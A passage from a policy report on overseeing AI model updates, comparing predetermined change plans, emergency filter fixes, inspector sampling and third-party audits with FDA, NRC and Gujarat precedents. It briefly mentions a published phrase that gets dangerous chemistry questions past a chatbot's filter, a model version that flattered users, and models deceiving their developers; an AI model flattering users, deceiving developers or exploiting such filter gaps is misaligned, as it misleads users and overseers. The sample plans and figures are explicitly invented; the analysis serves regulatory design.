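The first version used only chest scans. For the second, IMVARIA added another AI model that also considers the patient's age, sex and *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out. If any of this information is missing, the software uses the first version. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

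The plan set requirements for *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease that the software identifies, and *specificity*, the share of patients without it that the software rules out. The new version also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure, after allowing for chance.

| Measure | Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
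| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Change in sensitivity | Fall of less than 10 points | | Rise of 3.6 points (95% interval: −1.2 to +9.1) |
| Change in specificity | Fall of less than 10 points | | Rise of 1.4 points (95% interval: −0.5 to +3.7) |

The second version met all four requirements. The percentages mean that it correctly identified three more patients than the old version and raised three fewer false alarms. The versions disagreed about ten patients, so the new one must have been right about eight of them and the old one about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. The test therefore shows that the update did little or no harm, but not that it helped.

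The 10-point allowance is generous. Version 2 would probably still have met it if it had identified three fewer patients instead of three more. The 30% minimum would have been harder to meet, because a sensitivity of 37% in so small a group would not rule out a true value below 30%. A plan needs both kinds of limit, since a fixed minimum also stops a series of updates from using up the allowance repeatedly.

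Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study compared versions of the software rather than testing it afresh, because it reused the patients from the original trial. IMVARIA kept these patients out of the training data, but the test will become less informative if the company reuses them for every update. The company also took part in the study, and the paper does not report how the new version performed in hospitals after release.

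### How many devices have a plan

In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public summaries of all 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 and found predetermined change control plans for 28 of them (16.7%). In *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) report only 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024. The two figures are incompatible, and the first is probably more reliable because Almarie and colleagues checked each summary individually.

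These figures are early, and the field is growing. The FDA authorised AI devices 1,614 times between 1995 and June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

There is very little evidence on whether the plans work. The Fibresolve study shows that a manufacturer can follow one and publish the results. Nobody seems to have compared recalls or diagnostic errors between devices with and without plans, or counted how many updates failed their tests.

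### From one diagnosis to any question

Fibresolve answers one question, and doctors can eventually check most of its answers against a biopsy. But people ask chatbots about anything, and experts may disagree about whether an answer was harmful. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said the agency's guidance applies to medical devices that use generative AI. They had no specific recommendations for such devices, though, and advised manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency first.

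The safety filter is the part of a chatbot most like Fibresolve. A regulator can limit how often the filter blocks harmless content and how often it misses harmful content, then let the developer retrain it as long as it stays within those limits. A plan for the main model is harder to write because retraining can affect any answer. Advance approval is poorly suited to new tools because the old tests may not cover them.

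The EU's AI Act has its own exemption for planned changes, but Carvalho and colleagues criticize the Act for giving little detail on which changes qualify.

### A plan for monthly updates

The sample plan below for the imaginary chatbot assumes that a law requires outside approval for safety-relevant updates and that a regulator has approved release 4.2 as the baseline. All limits are invented.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
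|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining on conversations about subjects that the baseline tests cover; rewording the system prompt to change tone or layout; retraining the safety filter |
| Frequency | One update a month for 12 months, after which the plan expires |
| Dangerous requests | Refusal rate less than 0.5 points below release 4.2 |
| Dangerous requests spread over several messages | Share answered less than 1 point above release 4.2 |
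| Harmless requests | Wrongful refusals less than 1 point above release 4.2 |
| Harmful agreement | Less than 1 point above release 4.2 |
| Hacking and biology skills | Test scores less than 3 points above release 4.2 |
| Expert testers | Two days with each version; any new kind of harm stops the update |
| Release | 1% of users for a week, then everyone; release 4.2 stays ready for a rollback |
| Reports | All test results go to the regulator within five working days, including those of failed updates |

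The developer would need separate approval for any of these changes:

- new tools or permissions, such as making payments;
- raising the filter's cut-off above 0.80;
- replacing the main model with one trained from scratch;
- sending more than 15% of requests to the small model;
- offering the service to a new group, such as children, or for a new purpose, such as diagnosing illness;
- changing the test questions, the grader or the limits.

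Every limit refers to release 4.2, so twelve updates together have the same allowance as one. The developer must also show with 95% confidence that an update stays within each limit. Release 4.2 answers 3% of dangerous requests. To have an 80% chance of passing an update that changes nothing, the developer needs approximately

*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.005² ≈ 14,400

prompts for each version. The baseline test had only 2,000, so the developer would have to write many more before the plan could start. Even then, this one test would stop two or three harmless updates a year. With about 25,200 prompts, it would stop roughly one every two years.

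Suppose the June update includes new training on programming. The updated model passes the refusal tests, but its hacking score rises by six points, and a tester finds that it can now locate security flaws in a company's software. Like the hospital monitor that learned to predict instability, the model has gained a new skill. The developer has to submit the update for review, even if it considers the skill an improvement.

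The plan would save the regulator time. Twelve separate reviews of 300 hours each would take 3,600 hours a year. Even if reviewing the plan took 1,000 hours, the regulator would have 2,600 hours left to check reports and examine changes the plan excludes.

### What nobody foresaw

A plan can only include tests for effects that somebody foresaw, but the most worrying updates often have unexpected effects. Training on insecure code made models hostile on unrelated subjects, and the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back for excessive flattery had passed every test required for its release. A plan approved a few months earlier would probably have set no limit on flattery. Worse, OpenAI could have cited the regulator's approval of the plan as evidence that the update was safe.

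Supporters of plans can reply that separate review does not remove this problem. The FDA examined Vioxx itself and still missed the danger to the heart. A plan can also treat surprises as a reason to stop. In the sample plan, testers can halt an update over a harm that its limits don't cover, and the limited release gives staff a chance to notice problems before most users get the new version.

Advance approval works well for filters and small changes to instructions, whose effects are fairly easy to trace, but the case for it is weaker for retraining. An outside reviewer who sees each new version can ask about something that happened last week, whereas one who approves a plan has to choose most of the questions up to a year ahead. A regulator could restore part of that advantage by keeping the right to add tests during the year. For retraining, it could also start with a three-month plan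 and extend it only if the reports contain few surprises.

The change envelopes described earlier could serve as another acceptance test for a system that chooses between fixed options, though not yet for open-ended chat.

### Drug changes that cannot wait

Monthly updates are too slow to fix some faults. If someone publishes a phrase that gets questions about nerve agents past a chatbot's filter, the developer needs to block it that day. American rules for changes to approved drugs show how a regulator can allow urgent fixes without giving up control over other changes.

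The FDA sorts changes in how a company makes a drug by how likely they are to harm its quality.

| What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Get approval before selling drugs made with the change | A new recipe, or a looser limit on impurities |
| Notify the FDA and wait 30 days | In many cases, moving production of ordinary tablets to another factory |
| Notify the FDA and start at once | An extra purity test |
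| Report it in the next annual report | Removing a colouring |

During the 30-day wait, the FDA can tell the company that the change needs approval after all. It can also reject a change already made and order the company to stop distributing drugs made that way.

The rules let a company tighten its quality checks without waiting for permission, but not loosen them. If an extra purity test turns out to be unnecessary, the company may throw away some good tablets, but if it has to wait for permission to start testing, patients may swallow bad ones. With a looser limit, waiting may waste good tablets, but a mistake may let bad ones reach patients.

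The same reasoning applies to warnings. A company that learns of a new danger can usually add it to the drug's label as soon as it has notified the FDA, so it can't use the wait for approval as an excuse for delay. Diana Levine, an American musician, lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. The company argued that it could not be liable under state law for a label the FDA had approved. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against Wyeth, partly because it could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the agency.

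A change meant to improve safety can still do harm. Too many warnings may frighten patients away from a drug they need, so the FDA lets companies add a warning immediately only if they have new information to justify it.

### Tightening a filter today

An AI law that required prior approval would need a similar exception. Suppose the imaginary chatbot's developer learns that adding a published phrase to dangerous chemistry questions makes its filter score them too low. Most now score between 0.60 and 0.80, below the cut-off. Staff propose lowering the cut-off for chemistry to 0.60.

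| When | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| By 11:00 | Tries the new setting on 200 dangerous questions that use the phrase and 1,000 ordinary chemistry questions |
| By noon | Releases the change with two signatures, one from the safety manager's team |
| The same day | Tells the regulator what it changed and why, with the test results |
| Within 7 days | Runs the full baseline tests and sends the results |
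| Within 30 days | Proposes a permanent repair, such as a retrained filter |

The short test matters because the stricter filter may block people who need help. If the service has 100,000 harmless conversations about chemistry a day and the new setting blocks an extra 2% of them, 2,000 more people a day won't get an answer. Some may be asking what to do after mixing two cleaning products. The developer could reduce the harm by showing a poison-control centre's phone number whenever the filter blocks a question.

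Only a few kinds of change should qualify for this route: lowering a filter's cut-off, blocking a phrase, switching off a tool or returning to a version that the regulator has already approved. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o would have qualified. Retraining the main model would not qualify, even to make it refuse more, because retraining could have side effects. If a fault lay in the weights, the developer would have to restrict the service until it had tested a new version.

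### When everything becomes an emergency

Developers may be tempted to send non-urgent changes through the fast route to avoid the slow one. For example, a developer might lower the cut-off for chemistry to 0.60 and, in the same release, raise the one for hacking to 0.90 because customers have complained. If the developer tells the regulator only that this is an "urgent filter update", the regulator could easily miss the second change. The developer's release software should therefore automatically send the regulator a list of every setting that differs from the approved version, and the rules should ban unrelated changes from emergency releases.

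A firm can also create its own emergency by putting off a problem until there is no time for a normal review. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, can amend a licence without the usual public notice if a reactor would otherwise have to shut down or reduce its power. But the operator must explain why it could not avoid the emergency, and the agency will refuse to skip the notice if the operator caused the emergency by applying late. An AI regulator could similarly ask when staff first learned of a fault. If an engineer had reported the dangerous phrase six weeks earlier, the developer should still fix the filter that day but face a penalty for the delay.

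Expiry dates stop temporary measures from becoming permanent, but the rule must specify what happens when they expire. If the chemistry cut-off returned to 0.80 after 30 days, the original fault would return too. A stricter setting should therefore stay in place until the regulator approves a permanent repair or orders the developer to relax it. Permission to use an older version, which may have its own faults, could expire normally as long as the developer then had to restrict the service or submit a replacement.

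Repeated renewals can make an expiry date meaningless. The US Environmental Protection Agency can let a state use an unapproved pesticide in an emergency, normally for no more than a year. In 2019 it granted such exemptions to 11 states for sulfoxaflor, an insecticide highly toxic to bees. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group that opposed the decision, counted 10 states that had received the exemption for at least four years in a row.

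An AI regulator could allow one renewal and then require the normal application. Someone who did not sign the emergency release should review it within a few weeks, checking whether the danger was real, whether the change went further than necessary and how many harmless requests it blocked. If a developer repeatedly failed these reviews, the regulator could require its own approval even for urgent changes, except those that only switch something off.

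## Checking the developer's decisions afterwards

A regulator never sees most of the changes that a firm classifies as minor. If the firm classified some of them wrongly, somebody has to find out later, by reviewing the firm's records or by noticing that something has gone wrong.

American nuclear inspectors have done this kind of checking for decades. In their best-known failure, they chose the right change to examine but wrongly passed it.

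### New steam generators at San Onofre

The San Onofre plant in California had two working reactors, each with two steam generators. These are heat exchangers, about 20 metres tall, in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbines. Thousands of thin tubes keep the two supplies apart. The tubes were wearing out, so in 2004 the operator, Southern California Edison, ordered four new generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. It expected the whole project to cost about $680 million.

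Each new generator was as tall as the old one but 23.6 tons heavier, with 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and redesigned bars to stop the tubes vibrating. In 2006 Edison told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it would make the replacement under the rule that lets operators screen their own changes. Its engineers found that only three changes, all in calculation methods, needed a full evaluation. They marked the seven criteria for physical changes as not applicable and concluded that the new methods did not require NRC approval. Edison did get approval for some related changes to its operating limits, such as the rules for inspecting tubes.

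Three NRC inspectors visited in August and September 2009 for a routine check done every three years. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, they examined 35 items: eight full evaluations, 15 changes that Edison had screened as minor and 12 other modifications. One of the full evaluations covered the first pair of new generators. The inspector who reviewed it had come to the job straight from college and was on roughly his second inspection of this kind. He spent two or three days on the evaluation. The team found nothing wrong, and installation began that September.

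Edison's paperwork left out at least 14 changed calculation methods. When investigators later showed the inspector some of these omissions, he said that if he found one now and Edison could not justify it, he would immediately cite a violation. Two NRC specialists who reread the paperwork thought the inspection should have caught at least some of the faults. They also noted that inspectors did not have enough hours for a good review.

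On 31 January 2012, after 11 months of operation, a tube in one of the second reactor's new generators leaked, and Edison shut the reactor down. The leak was small, and Edison estimated that a member of the public could have received at most a tiny fraction of the permitted yearly dose of radiation. But more than 100 tubes had worn from rubbing against each other, and eight failed a pressure test, so they might have burst in an accident. The tubes had vibrated into one another because the flow of steam and water was harsher than the designers' computer model had predicted.

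Edison proposed restarting the less damaged reactor at 70% power, but in June 2013 it closed both for good.

### What the officials disagreed about

NRC officials gave the agency's Office of the Inspector General conflicting answers about whether the replacement had needed a licence amendment and whether an amendment review would have found the flaw.

| Official | Did it need an amendment? | Would a review have found the flaw? |
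|---|---|---|
| Former head of the regional office | The NRC should consider requiring one for such a major component | Reviewers would have asked good questions |
| His former deputy | Yes, in hindsight | Yes; the NRC would not have approved the design |
| The next deputy | Not on the evidence inspected, but nobody had inspected everything | Doubtful; reviewers might have accepted the model's results |
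| Acting head of the reactor office | Impossible to say, given the gaps in the record | No |

The former regional head gave the most specific reason to think a review would have helped. Edison's design allowed the mixture of steam and water to reach 95% steam by volume, while no other American plant went above 90%. A reviewer who knew the other plants could have noticed the difference without hindsight. The reviewer might still have accepted Edison's explanation, because the error was in a computer model that the NRC would not necessarily have rerun.

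NRC staff later took Edison's side on the amendment. Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) concluded in *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* that the rule was adequate even for large components. They thought Edison's mistakes in applying it had little to do with the leak, because nobody had recognised the design error when Edison evaluated the change. They recommended better training and clearer guidance for inspectors. Their argument is reasonable, but Dapas then headed the regional office whose inspectors had passed the paperwork, so he was partly reviewing his own organisation.

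Their argument also shows that honest self-screening can give the wrong answer. Edison's engineers used incorrect calculations to compare the new generators with the criteria. An AI developer is in the same position if it screens an update with a test that cannot detect the problem.

San Onofre was unusual. Of the 65 American plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them without an amendment and six had done so after getting one. The acting head of the reactor office said that the earlier replacements had gone ahead without trouble. If San Onofre was the only failure among the roughly 53 plants that went without an amendment, their failure rate was about 2%.

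The six replacements with an amendment are too few to show whether the extra review helped. If it made no difference and the failure rate was 2%, the chance of six successes in a row would still be 0.98⁶, or about 89%. Requiring an amendment every time would have meant more than 50 additional reviews to prevent at most one expensive failure that harmed nobody. That is a fair argument for leaving the decision to the operator, provided that somebody competently checks that decision.

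### How much a sample can catch

Inspectors see very little of what a firm has screened. At the national average of 475 screenings a year per reactor, San Onofre's two reactors would have produced about 2,850 in the three years between inspections, and about 30 of those would have led to a full evaluation. The 2009 team therefore read roughly a quarter of the evaluations but only about one in 190 of the changes that Edison had screened as minor, which is where most missed changes would be.

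Suppose an AI developer screens 475 updates as minor in a year and is wrong about 2% of them, which is nine or ten updates. If an inspector draws *n* updates at random, the chance of drawing at least one of the wrong ones is approximately

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

An inspector who draws a wrong decision may not recognise that it is wrong. The last column of the table assumes that the inspector recognises half of the wrong decisions they draw.

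| Updates drawn | Chance of drawing a mistake | Chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 26% | 14% |
| 35 | 51% | 30% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 150 | 95% | 78% |

A sample of 35, the size used at San Onofre, has about an even chance of including a mistake and less than a one-in-three chance of exposing it. Training inspectors better can help as much as enlarging the sample. An inspector who checked 35 updates and recognised every mistake would do almost as well as one who checked 70 and recognised half of the mistakes.

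NRC inspectors choose the changes that seem most likely to affect safety, which is how the generators came to be among the 35. This is a sensible way to find dangerous mistakes, but inspectors are less likely to choose a missed change if it looks harmless on paper. Because the sample is not random, it also gives no reliable estimate of how often the firm is wrong.

A former head of the NRC's reactor office argued that the system worked, citing a review covering 12 years that found 138 problems, all of low safety significance. American operators would have carried out nearly 600,000 screenings and evaluations in that time. Inspectors read only a small, selected share of them, so the 138 findings are weak evidence of how many mistakes the rest contained.

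Random checks can show how often the developer's decisions are wrong. If an inspector thoroughly rechecks 100 updates chosen at random and finds no mistakes, the inspector can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. A regulator could use half of its inspection time for random checks and the other half for updates that look risky.

Unlike the team at San Onofre, inspectors of AI models could also restore a model as it was before and after an update and test both versions, instead of relying on the developer's written reasons. This requires the developer to have kept its old versions.

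### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Governments often leave later checks to private auditors, whom the audited firm usually chooses and pays. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a regulator removes that pressure.

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certificates every two years and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The state could strike off any auditor who filed a false report.

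Factory owners, auditors and officials all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

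- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, up to 52,500 rupees for each audit, while the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

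Near the end, the engineers also made surprise checks at factories under the old system. There, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a reading.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So their honesty depended at least partly on who chose and paid them and on whether anyone checked their work.

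Factories under the new system also polluted less. When the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The largest reductions came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, including cutting off their electricity.

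The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accuracy bonuses helped on their own, but that evidence did not come from random assignment. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

### From factories to AI models

AI audits could easily have the same problem as those in Gujarat. An AI auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to describe a missed change as a reasonable judgement. To reduce this incentive, a regulator could collect a fee from every large developer, use the fees to pay auditors, and assign an auditor to each developer.

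Repeat checks should work even better for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions vary from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings. But a second auditor of an AI model can test the same saved version with the same questions and settings, and should get nearly the same result.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and hundreds of similar factories. Only a few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and some may already work for the developers they would audit. A developer might also reasonably object to giving a randomly chosen firm access to its most valuable secrets.

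The auditors in Gujarat compared each pollution reading with a legal limit. No equivalent limit exists for how often a chatbot may encourage a bad decision, so an AI auditor often has to judge whether the developer's own standard was sensible. Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution because the regulator could punish the worst factories. They would probably change much less at an AI company that faced no consequences for a bad report.

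### Audits of AI developers

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. A company must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise and checks the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls. Davis Wright Tremaine note that the law also requires screening for conflicts of interest and publication of the results.

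Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, although it can set security and confidentiality rules. But the developer hires the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Gujarat also had rules about auditors' competence, and auditors still filed false reports.

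California required no independent audits when Illinois passed its law. In September 2026, California adopted two laws about AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have created a public register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct, while SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models for developers that wanted a certificate. These original bills were mainly about making auditors more trustworthy, and neither would have required developers to have each update examined. Legislators changed both bills before passing them.

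The White House accord also calls for outside audits. But the six companies have until the end of January 2027 to agree on minimum standards for their internal controls, so it is not yet clear what an auditor would measure them against. In an audit of controls, the auditor mainly checks whether a company has a sensible procedure and follows it. OpenAI might have passed such an audit in April 2025, because it ran its required tests before releasing the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

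*Embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside a company for long periods instead of visiting once a year, could follow individual decisions more closely. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could hear a tester's doubts about an update before its release and ask why the company had classed the update as minor.

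The NRC similarly stations resident inspectors full time at nuclear plants, but they are government employees. A company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave, unless it has signed away that right. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for a year may also come to see things as the staff do. The Gujarat experiment offers little evidence on this, because its auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory.

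The table compares these arrangements with the system that worked in Gujarat. It leaves out California, whose original proposals did not require audits.

| | What the checker can see | Who chooses and pays | How often | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Pollution at the factory | Researchers chose at random; a central fund paid | Three visits a year, with 20% of readings repeated | The regulator could fine or close the factory |
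| Illinois | Everything reasonably necessary | The developer | Every year from 2028 | Possible civil penalties if the developer broke the law |
| White House accord | Internal controls | Apparently the company | Not yet clear | The company's board orders repairs |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially whatever employees can see | The company, unless it agrees otherwise | Continuously | The company decides |

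None of the AI arrangements clearly requires anyone to examine individual updates. Illinois comes closest, because a large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides which modified models need a public report. To check whether the developer followed that method, an auditor would have to look at some updates the developer decided not to report. But the auditor reports on whether the developer "substantially complied", so a few wrongly classified updates might not count as a failure.

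A yearly audit is also slow. A developer that updates its model weekly could release about 50 more versions before an auditor looked at a mistake from January. By then, going back to the version before the mistake would undo a year of other work.

### Rechecking the chatbot's minor updates

A regulator could also check screening decisions directly, without reviewing every update. Suppose the developer of the imaginary chatbot classifies 475 updates as minor each year. Every three months, the regulator draws ten of them at random, and an auditor paid from a central fund restores the chatbot versions from before and after each update. The auditor tests both versions with questions the developer has not seen, then compares the results with the reasons on the screening form. A second auditor repeats two of the ten checks.

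If each check takes 20 hours, the 40 first checks take 800 hours a year and the eight repeat checks take another 160. Reviewing all 475 updates before release, at 300 hours each, would take 142,500 hours.

If 2% of the decisions are wrong, the 40 checks have about a 55% chance of including at least one mistake in one year and 80% over two years. A developer that is often wrong would probably be caught, but most individual mistakes would escape because the regulator would draw any particular update only about 8% of the time. With a maximum fine of one million dollars, as in California, a developer that deliberately misclassified an update would face an expected fine of about $84,000, even if the auditors recognised every mistake in the sample. Avoiding a few weeks' delay to a popular product could easily be worth more than that.

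A larger penalty would help, and so would checking a larger sample of updates after the first mistake. The NRC expands its inspections when it finds serious faults, according to Dapas and colleagues. An AI regulator could likewise check 150 updates in the year after the mistake and charge the developer for the extra work.

### Incident reports

Users sometimes discover a missed change before inspectors do. They noticed GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's altered instructions within days, and doctors traced infections to the redesigned duodenoscope before the FDA noticed that it lacked clearance.

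User reports can reveal a change that a small sample would miss. In the opening example, an update raises dangerous answers from 100 to 300 a day. If users reported one in a hundred, the developer would receive about 21 reports a week instead of seven. Staff who counted them would soon suspect a problem.

Reporting works only if people recognise the harm. A user whose chatbot praises a foolish plan may be pleased with the answer and not report it. Staff also need to know which version gave the answer, so the developer should automatically attach the version number and the date of the last update to each report.

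The state laws require developers to report only the most serious incidents. In Illinois, the deadline is 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California normally allows 15 days. Its definition of a *critical safety incident* covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries caused by stolen weights or by losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An incident in which a chatbot persuaded one person to stop taking medicine would probably not qualify.

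The EU's Code of Practice covers more, because signatories should report serious harm to even one person's health if their model may have contributed to it. In its November 2026 report, the Carnegie group that includes Ziosi argues that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

A lower threshold would bring in more reports than officials could investigate individually. Officials could instead ask for monthly totals by type of harm and model version, and investigate only when the totals rose after an update. Developers would have to count the same way each month, or a change in the complaints form could look like a change in the model.

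### People inside the company

Employees may know that an update was wrongly screened long before users are harmed. Under the Illinois law, large developers must let employees report concerns anonymously, tell them the status of their report each month, and give directors and senior managers a quarterly summary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says employees can also call a hotline run by the state's attorney general. It describes these protections as stronger than California's and says New York's law has none.

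The quarterly summary is useful because it shows a warning to people other than the manager who may have ignored it. Anonymity is less reliable in a small team. If only three engineers worked on a filter, their manager could probably guess which one had complained.

Legal protection is also strongest for people who report a broken law, but a badly judged update may not break any. At San Onofre, one former official said that Edison knew some of the calculated flow speeds looked wrong but made an engineering judgement that they were acceptable. An engineer who disagreed could have reported a technical doubt, but no clear violation. An AI tester who thinks a new version "feels" slightly off has even less evidence. A developer could invite such reports by letting any employee request a second screening of an update without showing that anyone broke a rule.

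## Choosing which changes need prior approval

Checks after release catch a bad update only once people are using it. Checking before release can prevent this, but it also delays good updates, so whoever writes the rules has to decide which updates are worth delaying.

### A calculation for each class of update

Call an update defective if it makes the model unacceptably less safe. Requiring outside review of a class of updates pays when

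*q* × (*m*₁ − *m*₂) × *H* > *C*.

Here *q* is the share of updates in the class that are defective, *m*₁ is the share of those defects that internal sign-off misses, and *m*₂ is the share still missed when outsiders also review the updates. *H* is the average harm from a missed defect. *C* is the average cost of review and delay per update, including the cost of wrongly rejecting good updates.

All the figures that follow are invented. A developer makes 200 updates a year, of which four are defective, so *q* is 2%. Its own staff miss 30% of defects, and adding outside reviewers lowers this to 15%. A missed defect causes $100 million of harm, and each review costs $0.5 million. Reviewing every update would save

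0.02 × (0.30 − 0.15) × $100 million = $0.3 million per update,

which is less than it costs. Over the year, reviews costing $100 million would prevent $60 million of harm.

Now suppose that screeners flag 20 of the updates as risky, and that these include three of the four defective ones. Among the flagged updates *q* is 15%, so review saves

0.15 × (0.30 − 0.15) × $100 million = $2.25 million per update,

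more than four times its cost. Reviewing only these 20 would cost $10 million and prevent $45 million of harm.

The other 180 updates contain one defect in total, and reviewing them would save only about $0.08 million each. They need a separate calculation because an average across all 200 updates can mislead. If a missed defect caused $200 million of harm, reviewing all 200 would save $0.6 million per update and seem worthwhile, but three-quarters of that saving would come from the 20 flagged updates. Reviewing everything would leave society $20 million better off, compared with $80 million from reviewing only the flagged updates. Reviewing the unflagged updates is worthwhile only if a missed defect causes more than $600 million of harm.

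### How the answer changes

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Updates reviewed | Saving per update | Cost per update | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 flagged | $2.25 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| A missed defect causes $1 billion of harm | 180 unflagged | $0.83 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Staff roll back quickly, so the harm is only $10 million | 20 flagged | $0.23 million | $0.5 million | No |
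| Flags are no better than chance | 20 flagged | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | No |
| Outsiders reuse the developer's tests, so they still miss 27% of defects | 20 flagged | $0.45 million | $0.5 million | No |
| The update repairs a fault that causes $0.2 million of harm a day, and review takes 30 days | One flagged repair | $2.25 million | $6.5 million | No |

Flagging doesn't have to be very accurate in this example. If the 20 flagged updates included only one of the four defective ones, review would save $0.75 million per update and still be worth its cost, although the other three defective updates would get no outside review. The greater danger is a developer that flags safe updates and doesn't flag risky ones. Reviewers would find nothing wrong and might conclude that the developer was careful.

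The repair in the last row is worth reviewing, but a 30-day review is too long. Each day of waiting costs $0.2 million, so a review longer than about eight days would do more harm than good. This is the reason to let a developer tighten a filter first and answer questions about the change later.

Review can also change how people behave. If internal reviewers were less careful because someone else would check their work, the combined process might miss 25% of defects instead of 15%. Reviewing a flagged update would then save $0.75 million, a third of the original figure. But a developer that expects difficult questions may also find and fix a defect before it submits the update, and the calculation doesn't include that benefit.

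Nobody knows the real values for AI updates. Even a developer that found four defects in 200 updates could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 0.5% and 5%. Reviewing everything would save about $0.08 million per update at the lower rate and about $0.76 million at the higher rate, so a year of records could not settle whether universal review was worthwhile. Reviewing the 20 flagged updates would save roughly $0.5 million to $5.7 million per update, so the case for reviewing them is much stronger.

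A regulator could measure how often internal and outside reviewers miss defects by planting some. It could ask a trusted team to prepare 40 updates, half with a hidden defect, and give them to both groups without revealing which are defective. If both groups missed the same defects, paying for outside review would make little sense until the outside reviewers had better tests.

### Updates that nobody can take back

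For a reversible update, *H* depends mostly on how long the fault lasts. A fault that causes $10 million of harm a day costs $100 million if staff take ten days to notice it and $10 million if they withdraw the update within a day. Good monitoring and a working copy of the old version can therefore replace some prior review.

Fixes made after release cannot replace prior approval when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then download the model and run it privately, and the developer cannot delete those copies. If someone finds a quick way to remove the safeguards, the developer can publish a safer version, but people who want the unsafe one will keep it. Suppose this causes $20 million of harm a month for five years, or $1.2 billion in total. At the miss rates given earlier, outside review would be worth its cost even for a release that nobody had flagged.

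Waiting, by contrast, is easy to reverse. A developer that holds back the weights in May can still publish them in June, when it knows almost everything it needs to know about them, but it can't withdraw them once they are published. The calculation above leaves out the value of being able to decide later, so it understates the case for reviewing irreversible releases.

The benefits of publishing weights should also be considered. Independent researchers can examine the weights, and a hospital that runs its own copy need not worry that the supplier will change the model overnight. Because of these benefits, a long delay does more harm, but mistakes are still just as hard to correct.

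Even for an ordinary hosted model, a rollback cannot undo every harm, and it is hard to estimate how likely irreversible harms are. If one update in 1,000 had a defect that could cause $10 billion of harm, outside review would save $1.5 million per update, but if only one in 100,000 did, it would save $15,000. Regulators currently have no test that can show which rate is closer to the truth.

### What the economic theories assume

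A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would voluntarily buy outside review whenever it expected the review to save more money than it cost. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the American legal economist Steven Shavell examined when the threat of such payments is enough to make firms take proper care. He compared lawsuits with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

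Two of these points favour liability for AI updates. The developer usually knows more about an update than an official does, and courts need to act only when something goes wrong, whereas reviewers must be paid for every update they examine.

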